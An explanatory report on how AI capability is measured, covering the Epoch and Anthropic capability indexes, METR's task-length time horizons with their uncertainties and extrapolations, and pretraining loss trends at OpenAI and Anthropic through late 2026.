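Anthropic uses its own version of the index, the AECI, to track its models before and after release. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and Anthropic combines its results with Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the two datasets, so a score of 155 on the AECI need not indicate the same level of capability as 155 on the public ECI.

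Questions in internal benchmarks are less likely to be on the internet, and Anthropic can write harder ones as soon as it needs them. But outsiders can't inspect these benchmarks, and the company that trains the models also chooses the tests. Anthropic fits trend lines to the AECI to look for acceleration. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it reported an upward bend, but the size of the bend varied significantly when Anthropic changed the data or the method.

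A capability index can miss a large gain in a specific area. Anthropic's internal Model 2 scored only 1.5 AECI points above Mythos 5. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) equates this to about a month of progress, but notes a big jump on a test of whether the model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Zvi guesses that Anthropic didn't give the model many general skills because it built the model for internal use. If so, the AECI correctly recorded a small gain in breadth, but the other test was more useful for anyone worried about AI-driven research.

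### One ability or several

A single number is a good summary only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, which they do. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Agreement was nearly as high between benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, as between benchmarks of the same kind.

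Psychologists find a similar pattern in people. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on very different ones, and psychologists call this shared element the general factor. But there is reason to expect a stronger pattern among AI models. If you tested children aged 5 to 18 on arithmetic and vocabulary, the two scores would agree closely, mainly because older children are better at both. Newer AI models are likewise better at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates will tend to show high correlations for this reason. The correlations would be more informative if all the models had been released within a few months of each other.

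Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then further sums that capture what is left. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half of the variation and gives every benchmark a positive weight, so it looks like general capability. The second component is barely distinguishable from noise. Models score high on it if they are good at using computers and completing multi-step tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models; the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

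This pattern seems to be real, though small. Epoch AI also calculates the index from benchmarks in a single field, and its *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better in software engineering than their general ECI would suggest. The mathematics gap may be closing, as it was less than a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

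Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. Models may have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. Or they may have many separate abilities that all rise because developers pay for specialised training in each. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence of separate abilities, because Anthropic's investment in coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

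The difference matters for claims about superintelligence, which requires superiority at virtually everything, including tasks that have no benchmark. A rising ECI is evidence about those tasks too if there is one underlying ability, but if developers improve each ability separately, it is mainly evidence about what they have chosen to train. Researchers could check by testing models on something unlike anything in their training data and seeing whether the results follow the ECI, although outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

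Other researchers disagree about how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that year that found only one. It suggests such conflicts arise partly because researchers haven't agreed on which tests an analysis of AI should include.

A Bayesian version of the index from late August 2026 estimates four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has four "loadings", which measure how much it depends on each ability. The four abilities that emerged look like abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long agentic tasks, and old-fashioned question answering. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a version with one ability.

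However, only 6% of the analysis's table contained scores, and different runs produced different sets of abilities. The runs gave consistent abilities only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that new releases in a model family usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs put the human groups in noticeably different places. There is fairly strong evidence that one number leaves something out, but much weaker evidence for these particular four abilities.

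### Human experts on the scale

An ECI score would be easier to interpret if people had one too. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* treats groups of people as if they were AI models, using published human scores on the same benchmarks. On the paper's original scale, the results for technical and scientific tests were:

| Group | Capability | Nearby AI model |
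|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | |
| Skilled generalist (advanced education, other field) | 1.54 | Claude 3 Opus, slightly higher |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, equal |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | GPT-5, lower at 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | |

This expected order appeared only after the researchers removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks. These were tests such as ARC-AGI and HellaSwag, which are easy for people and used to be hard for AI models. With those tests included, the average human ranked above the domain experts.

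The index estimates difficulty from how AI models perform, so a puzzle that most models fail counts as hard even if nearly everyone can solve it. Ordinary people had mostly taken such puzzles and did very well on them, while the experts had mostly taken graduate-level science tests and did less well. When the researchers assigned experts perfect scores on the puzzles that average people found easy, most of the expert groups moved back above the average human, so their low ranking was partly due to missing data.

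Even without those tests, the human scores are based on very little data, with only two to four results for most groups. The two listed for top performers on technical tests are 90% from a leading player on a geography benchmark and 90% from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These people have different skills, and neither score is much evidence of the limits of human ability. The lab forecasts that AI will reach the top performers' level around October 2027, but its error margin doesn't include uncertainty about what that level is.

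The four-axis version avoids having to choose between AI's strengths and people's. In August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, the best models scored above every human group on this version in scientific knowledge and reasoning but below the experts in puzzle-solving. The human data are just as limited, but two separate comparisons are more informative than one average of a large lead and a large deficit.

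### The argument that capability has no good y-axis

Whether the line bends on a chart of AI capability over time depends on how the capability axis is spaced. Epoch AI says that its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Critics reply that equal increases in score don't represent equal increases in capability on the ECI or any other measure.

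1. Claims about speed need a scale with equal steps.

2. The size of the steps comes from the assumed curve. On the logistic curve with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 88% is 2 units of capability, and so is going from 88% to 98%. On a straight line, the second gain is only about a quarter of the first. Since Ho and colleagues found that both curves fit the data about equally well, the data don't show which spacing is right.

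3. Without an assumed curve, only order survives. Suppose each benchmark $b$ can have its own rising curve $f_b$, so that a model of capability $C$ scores $f_b(C)$. We can replace every $C$ with $g(C)$, where $g$ is any function that preserves order, and replace each curve with $f_b(g^{-1}(\cdot))$. Every predicted score stays exactly the same, yet steady progress can become acceleration, as it did in the earlier example when odds replaced abilities.

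4. Benchmarks follow the models. Epoch AI favours tests that are unsaturated and widely used, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven new ones entered the index in a single batch. If designers write more coding tests because models have become good at coding, "general capability" gradually comes to mean something closer to coding ability. New tests may also cover a narrower range of difficulty, which makes models rush through them. The ECI can correct for this with steeper slopes, but only if all benchmarks share the same basic curve, which the argument has already called into question.

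5. A perfect scale for answering questions still wouldn't be a scale of capability. In the Rasch model, each unit of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question, so the units have a clear meaning. (The ECI lacks even this. Ten points multiply the odds by about 2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI.) But doubling someone's odds of answering mathematics questions isn't the same as doubling their mathematical ability, and nobody has a rule for converting one into the other.

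Each premise seems right, though the third is weaker in practice than it looks. It allows any curve, including absurd ones, and most of these would make neighbouring models look implausibly far apart. The fifth applies to almost any test of a mental ability, so it is a reason to be modest about measurement in general rather than a defect specific to the ECI.

People's impressions of how much models have improved don't always agree with the index. In a version of the fit that included older data, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, yet many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that this may be because there were more notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or because the data on GPT-3 are sparse. Both explanations are plausible. A third possibility is that the scale exaggerates the later step, and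 there is no independent measure of capability to decide among the three.

### What defenders can say

Defenders can rank some gaps between models by size without claiming that every unit is equal or that one gap is exactly 1.8 times another. Large differences between gaps can remain when a different curve is used. GPT-4 scored 1% on the OTIS competition papers and GPT-5 scored 91%, while o3 and Grok 4 both scored 84% and were within two points of each other on FrontierMath. Hardly anyone would accept a scale on which the gap between o3 and Grok 4 was the larger one.

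The history of temperature measurement also gives some grounds for hope. Early thermometers disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently, but their readings were useful long before physicists developed a scale that didn't depend on the liquid. But physicists eventually used a theory of heat to determine the right spacing for the scale, and there is no comparable theory of capability.

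The index also has practical uses that don't require its steps to be equal. It takes little work to build because it reuses existing results. Testers can use it to estimate how a model would score on a benchmark it hasn't taken, then check the estimate later. They can also use it to find where a model is unusually strong. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks in this way to help judge whether Claude Mythos Preview was a real advance, and concluded that it was a major advance in developing exploits.

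Ho and colleagues hope the index can also give early warning of a sudden acceleration. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so an alarm would be a reason to investigate but not enough to show that progress had accelerated.

### Which claims survive

An index supports the claim that model A is more capable than model B if the intervals around their scores are far apart and "capable" means good at the kinds of task in the index. The claim is less certain when the models have different strengths. For example, adding a few coding benchmarks could reverse the order of a Claude model and an OpenAI model with similar scores.

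The claim that models now reach last year's level with less computing power also holds, because it only requires judging that two models are at about the same level. The size of the reduction is much less certain. Ho and colleagues estimate that the necessary training compute falls about sixfold a year, but their figures for different families of models range from almost no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

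A claim such as "progress this year was twice as fast as last year" holds only for a particular curve and set of benchmarks. A real speedup should also appear in other units, on tests that developers weren't targeting, and when the set of benchmarks stays the same throughout. Agreement with METR's time horizon is weaker support than it might seem, because METR also fits a logistic curve to a collection of tasks, so both measures could share the same distortion.

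Epoch AI claims that a ten-point increase is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This is a reasonable convention for drawing charts, but it is not a fact about AI.

No ECI score can yet show that a system is superintelligent. The scale has no maximum, its highest human levels come from a few people taking tests, and nobody has placed a large research organisation on it.

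## Measuring capability by the length of tasks completed

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in working time. A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. This unit is easy to interpret because most people have a rough idea of what an hour's work is, whereas an ECI score of 150 means little to anyone who doesn't know the index.

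### METR's procedure

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, add details from their reanalysis of the data.

1. METR collects tasks that a computer can grade, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it used for most of 2026 has 228, and the longest take people about 30 hours. Each task must be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.
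2. Skilled people attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, typically about four attempts per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one, two and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable times and relies on an expert's figure instead.
3. The model attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for cheating.
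4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is the same logistic one as before, with human time standing in for difficulty:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success and $t$ is the time a human takes on the task, in minutes. A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, and $\beta$ sets how much the chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. When $p$ is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$ minutes.

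For GPT-5, METR's original figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, records. Those two points give $\beta \approx 0.56$ and $\alpha \approx 4.0$, and the formula then gives the rest of the curve:

| Human time | 10 min | 25 min | 1 h | 2 h 17 min | 4 h | 8 h | 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's chance of success | 89% | 80% | 66% | 50% | 39% | 26% | 17% |

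### Why the 80 per cent horizon is so much shorter

GPT-5's curve falls slowly as tasks get longer. Halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by only about 1.8. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the task has to be about five and a half times shorter than one GPT-5 has a 50% chance of completing. On the same curve, taken literally, the 99% horizon is around 30 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

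Even the 80% figure depends partly on how a model performs on long tasks. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that a curve with two parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately. If a model improves only on long tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can fall even though the model hasn't got worse at any task.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation for why agents succeed less often at longer tasks: they run the same small risk of a fatal mistake for every minute the task would take a human. An agent's chance of success would then have a half-life, halving with every fixed increase in task length. Under this model, GPT-5's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 44 minutes, well above METR's figure of 25 minutes.

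One likely reason is that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian find the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent.

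This limits how much retrying can help. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the model would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. But if a third of the tasks are beyond the model, retrying can't raise its success rate much above two-thirds.

### Working time and human time

A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so one with an eight-hour horizon might finish an eight-hour task in two hours. An agent that runs for three days doesn't necessarily have a three-day horizon, because it may be slow or may be doing hundreds of short tasks in a row.

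METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers because the testers know nothing about the project beforehand. An employee who already knew the code would probably finish sooner, so an "eight-hour task" may take only a morning for the person who would normally do it.

The horizon applies only to the kinds of task METR tested. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. A headline such as "AI can now do two hours of work" leaves out the kind of work, the kind of worker and the model's 50% failure rate.

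### Seven months, then faster

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This was the standard figure for years, but it is now out of date.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, expanded the test from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. The recent trend changed more:

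| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The old and new trends since 2023 cover mostly the same AI models. On the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. About a fifth of the doubling time since 2023 therefore disappeared mainly because METR changed the test, partly because it had re-estimated fewer models. (The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old one's margin of error, which runs from 129 to 211 days. But the old figure of 165 is just outside the new one's, which runs from 107 to 161.)

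### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026 the best models could do most of what METR had to give them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, reports these figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The intervals for earlier models were much narrower:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
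|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | 3 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 covers 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at 131 days per doubling. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails, and it had very few left. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) counts 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. With so few long tasks, a couple of unusual ones can change the estimated length a lot.

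The human times for the long tasks were also weakly supported, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks and estimated the rest. Timing people on long tasks requires a lot of specialist labor, since having two people do each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours.

With so little data, small decisions in the analysis matter. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had cut recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. In May it added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

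METR responded with a harder set of tasks, TH2. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. They found that models did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. The 27-hour horizon is closer to three and a half working days than to the work week described in some coverage.

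A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between the two figures from version 1.1. The November result therefore supports the faster pace of recent years but doesn't show that progress has sped up again. The new tasks extend the range of the test, but Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of their human completion times are still estimates, which was already a weakness of the test.

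### What errors in the human times would do

METR treats its figure for the time a human needs for each task as exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) dropped this assumption, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

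Both results make sense on a logarithmic scale. If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too short by the same factor. Correcting the error moves the whole line up but doesn't change its slope. An error of that size in the November figure would put the true horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

Another problem is that METR averages only the successful attempts. Someone who gave up after six hours would presumably have needed longer than that to finish, but their time is left out of the average. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, models' horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

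Only errors that grow or shrink with task length would distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data can't test. If this made the long tasks look half as long as they should, relative to the short ones, the correction would add one doubling. Two years of progress at 3.6 months per doubling contain 6.7 doublings, so the true doubling time would be 3.1 months. If experts instead overestimated the long tasks twofold, it would be 4.2 months. Because so many times in the new set are estimates, the second error seems at least as likely as the first.

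Nguyen and Fithian examine a different assumption, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. This is roughly true of METR's tasks, except between two and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly changes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason why the assumption should hold beyond 30 hours. If difficulty also levelled off there, horizons would rise sharply without much improvement in the models.

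### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs have neither, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, tries to quantify the difference using tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI. Naam compares the 80% horizons on these tasks with those that METR's chart would imply for the same models. The actual horizons were about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, and the implied horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

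Those ratios are too uncertain to take literally. Naam derives the implied horizons from ECI scores, not METR measurements, and some of the tasks that employees try may be impossible for anyone. But other evidence points in the same direction. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, none met Epoch's standard for employees.

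For forecasting, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. A constant gap of 33 times is about five doublings, so real work would follow METR's chart with a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend on the chart. If that continued, the delay would keep getting longer. Four months of data from one company is very little evidence, though, and a few years of the same figures would be useful.

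### Extrapolating from 27 hours

At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows roughly tenfold a year, because it doubles 3.3 times and $2^{3.3}$ is about 10.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, counts a work-month as 167 hours and a work-year as 2,000. A work-year is 74 times as long as 27 hours:

$$\log_2 \frac{2000}{27} \approx 6.2 \text{ doublings}, \qquad 6.2 \times 3.6 \approx 22 \text{ months}$$

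From November 2026, that leads to about September 2028. A work-month is only 2.6 doublings away, or between nine and ten months.

These dates depend little on the starting point. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it moves the date for work-year tasks by about four months in either direction. Judging by the gap in METR's earlier results, 80% success instead of 50% requires about two more doublings, which adds seven to nine months. A change in the doubling time has a much larger effect. At the old seven-month pace, work-year tasks would be 43 months away.

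Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to forecast time horizons even a few months ahead. In January 2026 she guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. After Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she called her guess much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. Published figures have so far been closer to her first guess, although TH2 isn't the test she had in mind.

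It's tempting to continue the line all the way to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues' definition compares the system with tens of thousands of experts who work together for ten years. At the low end, that is

$$10{,}000 \times 10 \times 2{,}000 = 2 \times 10^8 \text{ hours},$$

or about 23 doublings from 27 hours. At 3.6 months each, the line gets there in a little under seven years, in 2033. Tripling the number of experts would delay it by less than six months.

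That date means very little, mainly because a team's total hours don't measure the length of a single task. No individual could do a task of $2 \times 10^8$ hours, which is 100,000 working years. A group gets through that much work by dividing it up, and under METR's own rule, work that people can easily split into independent pieces doesn't count as one long task.

Cotra suggests that most human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Five people wouldn't split up the work of debugging one small fault, but they could build different parts of a month-long software project at the same time. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the pieces. Superintelligence by this definition might then come long before the line reaches $2 \times 10^8$ hours.

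She doubts it would work completely, because large projects also benefit from people who understand the whole. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. Some problems may not divide at all, such as a conjecture a mathematician has to think about for a year. If a research field's best results depend on ideas like that, the line could reach $2 \times 10^8$ hours without a superintelligence. One of her colleagues at METR has proposed measuring tasks by the calendar time a large team would need, which would at least stop divisible tasks from counting as long tasks.

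The time-horizon trend also comes from software and related technical work with checkable answers, whereas superintelligence requires superiority at virtually everything. Superintelligence by definition also requires outperforming experts reliably, but a 50% horizon is the task length at which a system fails half the time.

Even for software, the length of a task is only part of what makes it hard. By March 2026, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would have taken a person weeks or months. Those projects were unusually well specified. Cotra thinks agents had horizons of over 100 hours on such work, while their measured horizon was about 12 hours.

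### Faster growth or a temporary boost

METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so a straight line means exponential growth. Some forecasters expect the line to bend upwards, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Others expect it to return to roughly its old slope.

One reason to think the trend in task length will bend upwards is that long tasks can be split into shorter ones. A person who can run a two-year project can often run a four-year one. If a model that can manage two months of work similarly needs only slightly better planning to manage four, later doublings of task length should be easier than earlier ones.

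AI also now helps to build AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. They now expect AI in 2027 that could replace all of a company's human researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. It is unclear whether the acceleration will compound, and METR's estimate is itself broad, since METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

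The argument that the boost is temporary is based on reinforcement learning, which used to take up a tiny share of the computing power for training, so developers could increase it much faster than they could build data centres. Once it accounts for a large share, it can grow only as fast as total computing power. The doubling time would then return to about seven months, though models would keep their gains. Two years at the faster pace produce horizons about nine times as long as two years at the slower one.

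The boost may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. METR's main tasks are of the same kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

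Reinforcement learning has not produced the sudden leaps that some people expected. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that greatly scaling up reinforcement learning could plausibly have produced eight-hour horizons by then. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress that year was faster than before but fairly smooth, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days, compared with every 210 days historically.

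*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable growth curves to the version 1.1 data. The curves describe past progress equally well but give very different forecasts, so the shape of past growth can't settle which forecast is right. The temporary-boost explanation accounts well for the timing of the speedup, but the slowdown it predicts had not appeared by November 2026. Direct evidence from inside one company supports the case for faster growth, but it is recent and may not apply to other companies.

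The table compares the two views with steady growth. In its faster-growth scenario, the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

| From 27 hours in November 2026 | Each doubling 10% quicker | Steady 3.6 months | Back to 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon after one year | 390 hours | 270 hours | 90 hours |
| Time until a work-year | 17 months | 22 months | 43 months |
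| Time until $2 \times 10^8$ hours | 33 months | 82 months | 160 months |

In the first column, the doubling times never add up to more than 36 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon would become infinite in November 2029. No real measurement could be infinite, and the horizon would have stopped usefully describing what the models can do long before then.

A year from now, a horizon near 90 hours would be good evidence for the temporary boost. Distinguishing 270 hours from 390 would be much harder, since they differ by a factor of only 1.4 and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spanned a factor of 12. METR would need many more tasks that take people several weeks, preferably with times measured from people who completed them.

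## Measuring how well a model predicts text

METR's time horizon requires long tasks and people to time on them, and METR was running short of both. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts text without either. They take text the model hasn't seen, such as a file of computer code, and check how much probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next.

### Loss, perplexity and compression

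At every point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Once the model has read the first three words, researchers note how much probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next one. They repeat this for the other tokens, convert each probability to its negative natural logarithm, and work out the mean:

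$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

This average is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity. Suppose a model gave "really" a probability of 5%, "like" 40% and "chocolate" 2%. Then

$$L = \frac{3.00 + 0.92 + 3.91}{3} = 2.61$$

Perplexity is $e^L$, which here is 13.6. On average, the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 14 equally likely tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

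A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. Claude Shannon showed that a token with probability $p$ can be stored in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, so likelier tokens get shorter codes. "Chocolate" takes 5.6 bits at a probability of 2%, and 4.6 bits at 4%. Dividing a loss by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits per token. A loss of 0.99 is 1.43 bits and a loss of 0.76 is 1.10 bits, so a model with the lower loss could store the same file in 23% less space (not counting the model itself).

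Predicting text can require understanding it. For example, knowing what a bug is helps a model predict the next line of the fix. But a model can also lower its loss without getting better at anything a user would notice. If it raises the probability it gives the right token from 60% to 90%, its loss on that token falls from 0.51 to 0.11, even though its best guess is the same.

### Pachocki's case for loss as the central measure

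In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from the much simpler process of training a compressor on a very large amount of data. He therefore considers progress in compression the key to understanding progress in AI, and proposes loss as a shared measure for comparing developers and setting safety standards.

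Loss has some practical advantages too. It summarises a broad range of abilities in one number, doesn't saturate as quickly as benchmarks do, and may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its models' losses on a fixed set of its internal code that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. OpenAI says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

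Loss has a floor, because no model can always predict whether a programmer will call a variable `count` or `total`. How large the improvement looks depends on where that floor is. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.5, going from 0.99 to 0.76 removed 47% of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.65, the same drop removed 68%. So equal drops in loss may not be equal improvements, even though loss has exact units.

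### The break in February 2026

OpenAI's pretraining losses began to fall much faster in early 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data, with a break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model.

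OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70, the start of Pachocki's next window, in two and a half months at the faster rate and in about a year and a half at the slower one.

The simplest explanation is that research on pretraining has sped up, perhaps with help from AI. But part of the contrast comes from how little loss had improved before. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2's loss was barely better than that of GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by about 0.08 in roughly a year, so the recent pace is about twice as fast as it was then, not seven times.

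In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks OpenAI was catching up. gw says it is widely known that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research, and used computing power it already had for several larger training runs in quick succession. gw doesn't claim this is definitely right, but thinks METR should have included it as the default explanation.

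Anthropic's losses are a useful check, since Anthropic wouldn't necessarily have stalled when OpenAI did. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply to Pachocki. The last column shows the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | – |
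| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | – |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

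机器之心 describes this curve as clearly steeper in 2026. Loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, from Mythos Preview to the November model. That comparison is a little unfair, because the company had already released Mythos Preview but not the November model.

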